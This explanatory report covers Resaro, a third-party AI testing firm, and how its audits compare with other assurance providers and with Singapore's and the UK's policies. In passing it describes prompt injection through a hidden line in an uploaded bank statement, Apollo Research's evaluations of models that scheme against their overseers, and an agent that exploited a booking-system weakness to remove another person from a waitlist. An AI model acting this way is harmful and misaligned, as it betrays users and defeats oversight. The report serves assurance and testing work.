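# Resaro and the market for third-party AI assurance

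## What is third-party AI assurance, and what does Resaro do?

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating an AI system and reporting the results so that others can judge whether to trust it for a stated use. It is third-party when the assessor did not build the system and is not buying or using it. Resaro, a small company with headquarters in Singapore and Munich, sells this service. It tests chatbots, image-recognition software and other AI systems for government, defence and business customers, often before the systems go live. In October 2026 it was among the first five firms that Singapore accredited as AI testers.

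### The terms, applied to one chatbot

The interior ministry of Baden-Württemberg, a state in south-west Germany, used to publish its crime figures as a PDF of several hundred pages. In 2026 it added a chatbot. When a citizen types a question, the software retrieves passages from the ministry's data and a language model uses them to write an answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The chatbot launched a few weeks before a state election, and the ministry had Resaro test it first. This account comes from *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, a report that Resaro led and published with Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups. Euro Security's *Police crime statistics for 2025* confirms that the chatbot exists but does not mention Resaro.

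Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and measuring what it does. A tester might ask the chatbot how many burglaries the police recorded in 2025 and compare the answer with the published figure. The tester might then repeat the question with spelling mistakes, and then try to persuade the chatbot to ignore its instructions.

An audit is a structured check against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. Test results can be part of the evidence, but an auditor of the chatbot might also want to know who is allowed to change its source data and what happens when a citizen complains about a wrong answer.

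Certification is a formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets a standard. The ministry could seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Its chatbot could still give out wrong burglary figures, because the standard does not cover how well a given system performs.

In accreditation, an authority examines whether an assessor is competent to do a defined kind of assessment. In 2025 UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, was close to finishing its review of seven firms that wanted to certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* for firms that test AI applications. The foundation warns buyers that accrediting a tester does not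 guarantee the safety of any system the firm has tested.

Any of these checks is first-party if the team that built the chatbot does it, and second-party if it is done by a buyer, such as a ministry testing a chatbot before purchase. The ministry did not write the software, but its budget and launch date depend on the outcome. Resaro's test was third-party, though a tester that relies on its clients' fees has interests of its own.

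It also matters whether the tester is testing a model or an application. A developer, the company that builds a language model, typically runs the model on a standard set of questions and publishes the percentage it got right. A deployer, such as the ministry, uses the model inside a larger application. The chatbot also has a search step, a collection of documents and written instructions to the model, and any of these can fail while the model itself works well. A test of the model alone would miss such failures. Partnership on AI and Resaro describe one in a research tool for lawyers, whose operator they do not name. The tool scored high on faithfulness, the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved text supports. But the search step often missed the most relevant rulings and statutes in the database, so a lawyer could get an answer that was properly sourced but incomplete.

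### The company

Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, founded Resaro in 2023. Temasek's deputy chief executive, Chia Song Hwee, traced the idea to 2019 in *Investing in Trustworthy AI* (2025), a speech at a forum the two companies co-hosted. He said Temasek began to look closely at AI that year, saw possible demand for assurance and then waited for the right time to offer it. The size of Temasek's current stake and Resaro's total funding are undisclosed. FounderNest's company database entry, *Resaro*, lists the total raised as "Not available". Resaro's job advertisement *Senior AI Engineer* gave its headcount as 17 in autumn 2025.

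April Chin and Olly Salzmann run the company as co-chief executives. Salzmann, a former partner at Deloitte Germany, joined when the company opened its Munich headquarters (Resaro, 2025). Sebastian Hallensleben, the chief trust officer, joined at the same time. He was then chair of the committee that drafts European AI standards for the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Later that year Resaro hired its chief technology officer, Stanimir Arnaudov, from the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, where he had built up a department of more than 100 engineers.

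Resaro openly seeks defence customers. A Singapore accelerator for defence technology picked the company to demonstrate how it benchmarks deepfake detectors, according to Cap Vista's *Tech Highlights*, and in Germany Resaro has a joint programme with TUM Venture Labs to stress-test the AI of defence start-ups. It also sells Clarity, which generates deepfakes so that agencies can test whether their detectors catch them. According to the IMDA directory, Clarity has more than 30 generation algorithms. Among civilian customers, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has written publicly about its work with Resaro. Others are known only from Resaro's descriptions, including a large healthcare provider that wanted software to pick out abnormal chest X-rays for earlier review. Resaro compared the software with a practising radiologist, and the provider then moved to a pilot at one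 clinic. Some business comes through partners such as Temus, a digital-services firm that, like Resaro, was established by Temasek, according to Resaro's announcement.

### What a client hands over and what it gets back

Resaro asks a client for a description of the AI system's purpose, access to the system through its programming interface, some initial test data, and the governance framework for which the client needs evidence, such as the EU AI Act or Singapore's AI Verify. Resaro's engineers then test the system across five risk dimensions, using test cases drawn from the framework as well as unusual situations and deliberate attacks. The client receives a report of the test results rather than a certificate. The report includes findings for each dimension, evidence matched to the framework's individual requirements, and recommended repairs.

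Resaro decides what to measure with its own scheme, the AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI). With the Baden-Württemberg chatbot, for example, Resaro and the ministry chose twelve indicators based on what mattered for this use. They covered factual accuracy, robustness (repeated, misspelt or off-topic questions), safety (bias, stereotypes, toxic replies), security (attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, in one message or over a whole conversation) and efficiency. Each indicator is a plain-language question with five possible answers, graded from A to E on a scale between inadequate and state-of-the-art, so that an official with no technical training can understand it.

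Every indicator must be based on something a program can observe and count. Data protection, for instance, is too abstract to measure, but software can check whether personal data appears in the answers. The measured value determines the grade, and the deployer decides which grade is good enough for each case. A chatbot for a company's own staff, for example, needs less resistance to hostile users than one open to the public. Resaro does not add the grades up, because a good grade for accuracy could then hide a bad one for security.

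The twelve grades formed the core of a recommendation to the minister on whether to launch the chatbot. Ministry staff could also examine individual prompts to see where the chatbot reached its limits. The chatbot launched, and Partnership on AI and Resaro write that it has since performed as expected. They do not report the grades or any figures on its use, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

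Resaro wants grades that let buyers compare products, but it also wants indicators that fit each use case, and it has not fully resolved the tension between the two. Two chatbots with a B for robustness are comparable only if both took the same tests and were graded with the same cut-offs. A common standard would help, and Resaro is preparing ASQI for standardisation at ETSI, one of the European standards organisations. The scheme is still changing. Resaro's website has put the usual number of indicators at about two dozen, while the report with Partnership on AI has around fifteen. Outsiders can at least try the tests with Resaro's *ASQI Engineer*, a free open-source program that runs packaged tests and scores them automatically, with chatbots as its first focus.

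### From testing service to testing software

Resaro's commercial product is the Approved Intelligence Platform. It keeps a register of the systems under test and a library of ASQI test plans, runs the plans automatically, and produces a scorecard for managers and a detailed report for engineers. Separate modules test language models, test computer vision systems and generate synthetic test data. This description comes from Resaro and appears in *Resaro's Approved Intelligence Platform (AIP)*, an entry in a public OECD catalogue. The OECD states that it neither vets nor endorses the tools listed there. Customers can install the platform on their own premises with no outside connection, which is nearly a requirement for defence work.

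In *Our Story* Resaro says its platform grew out of its testing work, as engineers built what they learned from each job into the tools. In May 2026 Resaro was offering evaluations by its own engineers, arguing that a company's internal tests do not meet the standard of independence that regulators and large clients expect. By December its homepage led with "continuous testing and validation", meaning software that a customer's engineers build into their own development process. The software runs the same tests every time a programmer proposes a change and returns a pass or a fail. This was a change of emphasis, since Resaro's *Approved Intelligence Platform* already listed this use in May.

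When a company's own engineers run Resaro's software on the company's own system, the result is a first-party check, even though Resaro wrote the software. The customer is therefore buying a tool rather than a third-party assessment. Whether a firm can both sell the tools and judge the systems is a separate problem. Giving every change a pass or fail is also slightly at odds with an index designed to avoid pass-or-fail results, although a customer could set the pass mark at a chosen grade.

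### The audit of a testimonial writer

Resaro's most fully documented job is a bias audit for GovTech, which the OECD added to its catalogue as *Resaro's Bias Audit* (2024). GovTech had built Appraiser, a tool that drafts testimonials for school students applying to universities and scholarships. A teacher enters the student's achievements and a few descriptive phrases, a language model writes a draft, and the teacher edits it before the school's head approves it. The teacher also enters the student's gender so that the draft uses the right pronouns. Race is not an input, but a model can infer it from a name. GovTech's *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials* describes how the agency and Resaro checked whether such inferences changed the text.

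GovTech and Resaro drew on *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which found gender bias in reference letters written by language models. Wan and colleagues compared the share of sentences that were formal, positive or "agentic" in letters for men and women, and checked the differences with t-tests. GovTech and Resaro wanted to compare races as well, and to hold the student's record constant.

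So they created artificial students by combining personal qualities, co-curricular records and academic results into many different profiles, and attached each profile to one of eight names. Each name signalled a gender and one of four groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Eurasian). They then used Appraiser to generate 3,520 testimonials, or 440 per name if the names had equal shares. Because the profiles were otherwise the same across names, any systematic difference in the text between names would have to come from the name.

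The team scored the testimonials with software. One classifier rated how positive the text was. Another rated the formality of each sentence, and the team averaged those ratings over the testimonial. They also sorted the adjectives into seven categories that earlier research had linked to gender stereotypes: assertiveness, independence, instrumental competence, leadership competence, concern for others, sociability and emotional sensitivity. For each testimonial they worked out what percentage of the adjectives fell into each category. That made nine measures, and for each one they fitted a regression which in outline looks like this:

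score = a + b × female + c₁ × Malay + c₂ × Indian + c₃ × Eurasian + d × (the student's attributes) + error

The comparison group is male and Chinese, so the coefficient b is the average difference a female name makes when the record stays the same, and c₁ is the average difference between a Malay and a Chinese name. If these coefficients were statistically significant and large enough to matter, the team would count that as bias.

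They found no significant differences by gender or race on any of the nine measures, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The result held when they added terms for combinations of gender and race, to check whether Malay girls, for example, fared differently from what the separate effects of gender and race would predict. The student's record did affect the text. If the prompt mentioned that a student was competitive, the draft was significantly more likely to contain assertive adjectives.

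GovTech concluded that Appraiser "does not produce biased testimonials", which is somewhat stronger than the study's design supports. A null result rules out only differences large enough for the sample to detect, though with 3,520 texts any undetected difference would have to be fairly small. The study used one name for each of eight combinations of gender and race, so it cannot separate the effect of being read as an Indian girl, for example, from the effect of that particular name. The regressions also estimate averages over all profiles, and the team reported no terms that combined gender with individual attributes. The analysis could therefore miss a model that played down leadership only for girls with strong leadership records.

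The more important gap is that the audit did not test how teachers describe their students. Each artificial student had the same descriptions whatever the name, but real teachers may describe boys and girls differently, and Appraiser would then pass the difference on. Resaro acknowledges similar limits in *Resaro's Bias Audit*, its entry in the UK government's collection of assurance case studies. It says that the inputs were based on student profiles from the agency, that users may behave differently in practice, and that the audit may not represent the whole process in which schools use the tool. Resaro adds that changes in the underlying model make repeat audits necessary.

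Later figures support this. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* applies the same design, again with 3,520 profiles, to language models in general, and by August 2026 it covered 79 models. Its disparity score is based on the largest statistically significant effect of gender or ethnicity, and lower is better. Scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.92, with an average of 0.275. This range partly supports the Appraiser audit, since the method evidently can find differences where they exist. It also means the audit's clean result applied to one model in one tool, and GovTech could not assume it would hold if the model changed.

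The team also read a sample of the testimonials and found problems that the statistics had missed. In a small proportion, the model had invented characteristics for a student or exaggerated the ones it was given. It also misinterpreted what some Singapore school awards signify. GovTech did not consider the invented characteristics a serious obstacle, because teachers review every draft, but said they were still being studied. Resaro reports in its UK entry that the product's design and guardrails later addressed both problems.

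### The test of an anti-money-laundering assistant

In 2025, Tookitaki, which sells software for fighting financial crime, had Resaro test its assistant FinMate as part of Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot. When a bank's system flags a suspicious customer or payment, FinMate summarizes the alert for the investigator and answers questions about it in a chat window. One concern was accuracy, because a wrong name or amount could lead an investigator to the wrong decision. The other was that staff might misuse FinMate, for instance by asking for another customer's personal data or for tips on closing alerts automatically.

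The AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes the test. No real client data was available, so Resaro created alerts with known facts. It had FinMate write 400 summaries: 200 in English that varied in the number of people involved, 100 in Mandarin, and 100 from data to which Resaro had added typing errors, negative ages and contradictory fields. A program then extracted the facts from each summary and compared them with the originals. Precision is the share of stated facts that are correct, and recall is the share of required facts that the summary includes. Resaro also asked the chat assistant 300 questions, including some that it should refuse to answer.

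The work took about 120 hours of Resaro's time and 30 of Tookitaki's, plus about 290 Singapore dollars in computing costs. Much of the effort went into writing custom programs to extract facts from inconsistently formatted answers. Neither the AI Verify Foundation nor Resaro published scores, but Resaro wrote in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that the testing had helped confirm that FinMate's controls were "airtight". In the same article, Tookitaki's chief executive praised the work and said it had improved the product.

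The article also includes a finding that applies beyond FinMate. Resaro reports that the same language model, used in different systems, could pass or fail tests for hallucination (made-up content) depending on the prompt's structure and the subject area. If so, a deployer cannot rely on a developer's published hallucination rate and has to test its own application. The legal research tool supports the same conclusion, since its fault was in the search step. But Resaro does not name the model or the systems or give pass rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was.

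## How does Resaro compare with other firms that test, audit or certify AI?

Suppose a bank is buying an AI customer service agent that answers questions about fees, looks up balances and blocks lost cards. The vendor built the agent on another company's language model. The bank wants to know whether the agent will quote wrong fees, reveal one customer's balance to another or block the wrong card. It could hire Resaro to find out. But the vendor may already have an auditor's report, a certificate or security test results, and each is evidence of something different.

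The industry has no settled way to classify the firms behind such documents. The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, puts technical assessments in one category and assurance and auditing in another, but notes that many firms work in several categories. Resaro's *A Field Guide to the AI Assurance Ecosystem* groups voluntary testing with certification and separates both from advisory and audit firms. It also has a category for notified bodies, which have a legal mandate to carry out compulsory checks of high-risk AI under laws such as the EU AI Act. Sorting providers by what they examine is more useful for the bank.

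| Provider | What it examines | Criteria | Access | Who usually pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resaro and similar testers | A running AI application | Risks and measures chosen for the use | For Resaro, the programming interface, a description and test data | Developer or deployer | Test report |
| Accounting firms | Mostly a company's controls, sometimes the application | SOC 2 or other agreed criteria | Records, staff and systems | The company examined | Auditor's report |
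| Certification bodies | How an organisation manages AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, records and staff | The organisation seeking the certificate | Certificate |
| Security testers | Ways to attack the system | Lists of known weaknesses, plus the tester's judgement | Agreed for each job | The system's owner or buyer | Report of weaknesses and repairs |
| AICPA and AIUC (pilot) | A vendor's controls and its agent's behaviour | SOC 2 and AIUC-1 | Code, settings, logs and the agent itself | The vendor | Combined assurance certification |
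| Frontier-model evaluators | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour of a model | The evaluator's own experiments | The model, sometimes before release | Donors or developers | Research report or part of the developer's safety report |

### Specialist testers

Resaro's closest competitors are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan. Singapore accredited all three, along with Resaro and PwC Singapore, on 14 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The accreditation is for firms that sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, so a company that only sells testing software does not qualify.

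Any of the four specialists could in principle test the bank's agent before launch. The tester could ask it hundreds of questions, check the answers against the bank's fee schedule, and try to extract another customer's balance. The main advantage of this kind of provider is that the results would apply to the agent with the bank's own documents and settings.

The results would also go out of date. The AI Verify Foundation warns buyers that an accredited firm's assessment does not cover later changes to the system, differences in how it is deployed, or risks from connecting it to other companies' systems. For example, if the tester used a copy of the system with no link to the bank's real card database, the test could miss a fault in that link.

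Accreditation gives the bank little help in choosing among the four. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that it recognises specific testing competencies and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system. AsiaOne does not list each firm's competencies, so the bank would need to ask, particularly because its agent takes actions as well as replying to customers. An agent can tell a customer that it has blocked her card when it has blocked someone else's. A tester who reads only the reply will miss this, so IMDA's new guide to testing agents recommends examining what the agent does throughout a task.

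### Accounting and professional services firms

PwC Singapore holds the same accreditation as Resaro, so the bank could hire it for much the same job. PwC is much larger, with an international network of more than 364,000 people according to PwC UK, while Resaro had 17 in autumn 2025. PwC UK has announced its own assurance service for AI systems, but the Singapore accreditation does not cover it.

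Most accounting firms come to AI from examining controls, which are rules or mechanisms meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a requirement that two people approve any change to the agent's instructions. In the United States the usual product is a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. A certified public accountant examines the controls that a service company, such as a cloud provider or payroll processor, has over its customers' data. The report gives those customers independent assurance that the controls are well designed and work in practice (Journal of Accountancy podcast, 2026). SOC 2, the version most relevant to software vendors, uses criteria for information systems published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In October 2026 the institute opened a consultation on changing them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria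 update*).

The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* predicts that accountants' evaluations of AI will look much like SOC examinations, and notes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software. KPMG already sells AI attestation against SOC and several other frameworks, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*.

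A SOC 2 report on the vendor could show the bank that two people approved every change to the agent's instructions, but not whether the instructions work. The agent could follow approved instructions and still quote the wrong overdraft fee every day. The bank should also check who wrote the report and how much they examined, since the Journal of Accountancy podcast raised concerns about technology vendors that promise "fast and easy" SOC reports.

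The type of firm therefore does not determine the type of evidence. PwC Singapore could test the agent, examine the vendor's controls, or do both under separate contracts, so the bank has to check which of these the vendor paid for.

### Certification bodies

Certification bodies assess organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Either the vendor or the bank could seek a certificate, because the standard applies to companies that make AI products or build AI into their operations.

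In November 2025 BSI, the British standards and certification company, became the first firm that UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, though it already held accreditation from the Dutch authority, the Raad voor Accreditatie (BSI, 2025). UKAS assessed BSI against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the competence, impartiality and consistency of certification bodies. The first group of seven applicants also included Schellman, an American compliance firm, and Alcumus ISOQAR, which has since gained accreditation. UKAS had 12 more organisations in a second group.

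BSI used the occasion to warn of a "wild west" of unaccredited firms selling AI audits. It has a commercial interest in that warning, but the distinction between accredited and unaccredited firms is useful to the bank. Any firm can issue a certificate, but accreditation at least means that an outside authority has checked the firm.

UKAS examines BSI, and BSI examines the vendor's management, but nobody in this chain has to measure how often the agent is right. The bank could reasonably conclude that the vendor has assigned responsibility for AI risks and has a process for dealing with them. BSI goes further, saying certification demonstrates that a client's AI systems are "developed and managed responsibly, transparently, and ethically". That claim is too strong if the bank applies it to this particular agent.

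A Resaro test has the opposite weakness. It could show that the agent quotes the right fee 98 times out of 100, but not whether the vendor would notice if that figure later fell to 80. A cautious bank would want both kinds of evidence.

### Security testers

In a penetration test, specialists attack a client's systems with its permission so that the client can fix the weaknesses they find. Language models have created new ways to attack a system, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. A customer might upload a bank statement containing a hidden line that tells the agent to reveal other people's transactions. Many testers work from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a public list of common weaknesses. Kroll's *AI Security Testing* describes the list as a baseline, to which the firm adds risks specific to the client's application.

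CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched an accreditation in August 2026 for security testing of generative AI and systems that use large language models (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods, tools and quality controls, and the standard of evidence behind its conclusions. Applicants must already hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, the scope includes the model's data sources, memory and plugins, as well as downstream systems that its outputs influence.

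On 28 July 2026, CREST launched another AI scheme with a confusingly similar purpose. The AI-Enabled Penetration Testing accreditation is for firms that use AI in their own testing, even if the client's system contains no AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten accredited firms, including ImmuniWeb and Packetlabs. Accreditation shows that a firm uses AI under proper supervision, but it doesn't prove to the bank that the firm can test a customer-service agent.

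Resaro's work overlaps with this, since its test of the police-statistics chatbot included attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. CREST's scope is much wider. For an agent that can block cards, the bank would probably also want a security tester to attack the connections to its internal systems. But a security tester would not normally check whether the agent correctly answers an honest customer's question about overdraft fees.

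### The AICPA and AIUC offering

One new product is meant to combine examining controls with testing behaviour. In October 2026 the AICPA announced a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the result as combined assurance under SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The product is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy.

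The AIUC-1 half already exists as a separate certificate, so it is easier to see how it works. The vendor and its assessors first decide which agents to include, usually starting with the riskiest. AIUC then helps the vendor find and close gaps in its policies and safeguards. Schellman, which audits against the standard, says the whole process typically takes four to eight weeks. An auditor reviews the production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, another auditing firm. AIUC itself runs the technical tests, which use thousands of adversarial prompts and cover security, safety, reliability and other risks. Controls are reviewed every year and the adversarial tests are repeated every quarter, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists certified companies in its registry.

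KPMG put one of its own agents, aIQ Capture, through this process. The agent interviews KPMG staff by voice and summarises what they know. KPMG says it had the agent independently tested and certified before endorsing it. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that certification is evidence of rigour but does not eliminate risk.

Quarterly retesting would serve the bank better than a single report, because vendors often change models and instructions. Neither a one-off Resaro test nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides this retesting. Resaro's platform can repeat tests far more often than once a quarter, but when the vendor's engineers run the tests, the bank no longer has a third-party result.

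The certificate's weakness is that the vendor chooses which agent to submit and how to define its boundaries. If AIUC tested a standard version, the bank would not know how the agent performs with the bank's own fee schedule and card system. The partners say their joint offering is the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Until the pilot ends, buyers have little basis for judging that claim. Meanwhile, the bank could ask the vendor for a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate separately.

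### Evaluators of frontier models

METR and Apollo Research study the most capable AI models, mostly to assess danger to society rather than fitness for a job. METR, an American non-profit funded mainly by donations, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which started in London, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding this from the people who oversee it. Developers sometimes give such evaluators access before release, as OpenAI did when Apollo tested its o1 model in 2024. OpenAI included a summary of Apollo's findings in the safety report it published with the model.

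The bank would normally read this work rather than commission it. If an evaluator had found the agent's underlying model deceiving its overseers in experiments, the bank might reasonably limit what the agent can do without human approval. But the evaluators would have studied the model without the bank's documents, instructions or card system, so their reports would not help the bank estimate how often the agent will give customers the wrong fee.

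### What is distinctive about Resaro

Resaro is one of several firms that could test the bank's agent as a whole application, and one of five with Singapore's accreditation. Its best-documented strength is that outsiders can follow some of its work in detail. GovTech and the AI Verify Foundation published accounts of the Appraiser and FinMate tests, and anyone can inspect the code of Resaro's free testing software. Buyers can use this material to judge Resaro's methods, but not to tell whether it finds more faults than its competitors, because no other firm tested Appraiser or FinMate alongside it.

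Resaro's range, from chatbots to medical images and deepfake detectors, also looks unusual for such a small firm, but the evidence here is thinner. Singapore's scheme covers generative AI applications, so the accreditation does not extend to Resaro's work on chest X-rays or deepfake detectors. A defence accelerator picked Resaro to demonstrate its deepfake benchmarks, which shows outside interest but not how good the benchmarks are. Resaro is the only source for the account of the X-ray project.

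Resaro's quality index, which gives grades from A to E, clearly differs in design from a certificate, though the detailed account of the grades comes from a report that Resaro led. If Resaro graded one vendor's agent and Vulcan tested another's by a different method, a bank comparing the two reports could not tell which agent to buy.

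## How are Singapore and the UK trying to build this market?

Singapore and the UK both want to make testers' reports easier to compare, because a bank that cannot compare two reports has less reason to pay for either. Singapore had firms test real applications, turned the lessons into written guidance, and then began accrediting firms that could follow it. The UK's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out a plan to begin with individual practitioners and accredit firms later.

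### Singapore's pilot, sandbox and starter kits

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 firms that could test it. In one pairing, Resaro tested FinMate, an anti-money-laundering assistant. DSIT later cited the pilot as an example of other countries funding research that the UK lacked.

The foundation drew four lessons. Deployers should choose tests that suit the risks of their own application. They should not expect suitable test data to exist already (Resaro had to invent alerts for FinMate). Testers often need to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers. A language model can grade far more answers than people can, but people have to check its grading. These lessons concern testing methods, and the pilot is a poor guide to how many other organisations would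 pay for a test because its participants volunteered.

In July 2025 the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers AI agents. The Sandbox then supplied material for official guidance, according to AsiaOne.

That guidance consists of two starter kits. The first, from January 2026, covers applications built on language models, such as chatbots. IMDA announced the second, for agents, on 14 October. It has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and the agent's activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) lists what a tester should check, including which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions.

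An incident that IMDA's chief executive mentioned at the launch shows why an agent's steps matter. A user in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have counted that as a success.

IMDA consulted more than 20 deployers and testers on the agent kit, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so some of the companies that helped shape the guidance also sell agents. Deployers can follow the kits with their own staff, so the kits do not by themselves create work for outside testers, but they give buyers and testers a common list to use when negotiating a contract.

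### The AI Tester Accreditation Programme

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced AI TAP on 18 May 2026. According to the Singapore Economic Development Board (2026), the foundation's reason for AI TAP was that nobody had clearly defined what counts as a qualified AI testing firm, so businesses struggled to find one.

An applicant goes through two assessments. The technical one is based on the testing services that the firm claims to offer, and the foundation checks those claims against guidelines such as the January starter kit. For example, a firm that says it can test chatbots for made-up answers has to show that it can.

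The second assessment covers the company. The firm needs a relevant track record, a commitment to do business in Singapore, sustainable finances and enough operational capacity to deliver the work. Its declared business must also match what it can do. The AI Verify Foundation gives no thresholds in its description of the programme, so outsiders cannot tell how long a track record or how much money is enough.

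The foundation charges nothing for applications or accreditation, saying it wants to keep the barrier low for capable firms. Accreditation lasts 12 months. At renewal, a firm has to show that it is still competent, and the foundation can update the standard it applies. Annual renewal is sensible because testing methods change quickly, but small firms have to find time for the paperwork every year.

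When IMDA announced the first five accredited firms in October, its chief executive encouraged more experienced testers to apply.

Accreditation does not show that a firm did a good job on a particular contract. The foundation also leaves the buyer responsible for deciding which risks to accept and adding any further safeguards.

### Why the UK started with people

DSIT identified four barriers to third-party assurance:

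- **Quality.** Buyers cannot easily tell good services from bad ones. DSIT cites research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
- **Skills.** An assessor may need to know machine learning, law and governance. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because courses are expensive or of little practical use.
- **Information access.** Clients may withhold training data or details of a model to protect commercial secrets. They may also hand over too much and create a security risk.
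- **Innovation.** New AI capabilities need new tests, but the market offers weak incentives to develop them.

DSIT then compared three ways of raising quality. The first, professionalisation, certifies or registers individuals. The second, process certification, gives a firm a quality mark for a particular method, such as how it audits for bias. The third, accreditation, assesses the firm itself.

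DSIT judged the market too immature for the second and third. The standards for testing and bias audits are new and few firms use them, so a certificate might give a false impression of consensus. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, and a certified method is hard to change when better ones appear. DSIT was also worried about cost. It pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and many firms have opted out because of the expense.

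It objected to accrediting firms because they offer too many different services for one set of requirements to cover. Accreditors had few standards to use, although UKAS was already piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers and has since accredited BSI.

These are good reasons not to accredit "AI assurance firms" in general, but they make a weaker case against accrediting firms for one well-defined service. Singapore has done that for technical tests of generative AI applications, and CREST has done it for security testing, without first needing agreement on every kind of assurance.

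Professionalisation also depends on some of what DSIT found missing, since an examination for AI testers requires agreement on what good testing is. DSIT partly accepted this, saying that a regulated professional body would be premature and that the first task was to define skills and write a code of ethics. The case for starting with skills and ethics is that competent people can adapt to a new system that a certified procedure may not fit. Professional rules can also cover auditors and advisers who never run a test.

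Accountants see less of a gap. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, welcomed the plan, but its head of technology policy, Esther Mallowah, said that assessors can already apply a general assurance standard, ISAE 3000, to AI. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), she left open whether that standard is sufficient. ISAE 3000 sets out how to plan an engagement, gather evidence and report a conclusion, but it does not set an acceptable error rate for a chatbot.

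### The consortium and a rival certificate

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, DSIT launched the promised consortium to prepare the new profession. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute, joined by two independent experts. No specialist testing company belongs to this core group. Companies contribute through an advisory group led by techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

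By the end of the consortium's initial one-year term, its members should have produced a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the information that assessors need from clients. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* adds recommendations on data standards and the profession's future, and describes a professional register as a likely way for people to show that they follow the code. The consortium's work could help a tester negotiate access to a client's system, but it will not give buyers a list of competent firms.

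One form of personal certification is now available without the consortium. On 18 August 2026 UKAS accredited PECB, a certification body, to certify people as lead implementers and lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 (PECB, 2026). This fills part of a gap, because no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance when DSIT wrote the roadmap. But the certificates cover management systems, so a certified auditor may never have tested an AI system.

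### A new government and an £11 million fund

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, moved to the Cabinet Office. The document does not mention AI assurance. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned.

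Even so, the main parts of the policy have survived. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister who launched the consortium, kept the AI brief and now holds it jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), as Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026) reports. The consortium was still working in September. A BIST official was due to give the government's keynote at the November launch of a new Centre for AI Measurement, which suggests that BIST has taken on at least part of the policy. But Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, who led DSIT's work on assurance, has moved to the consultancy Frontier Economics, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*.

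The status of the funding is less clear. In the roadmap, the government promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In March, Narayan told Parliament that the government was still setting up the fund, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), updated in late July, describes it as active but lists no awards. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) still referred to the fund "as it opens for applications".

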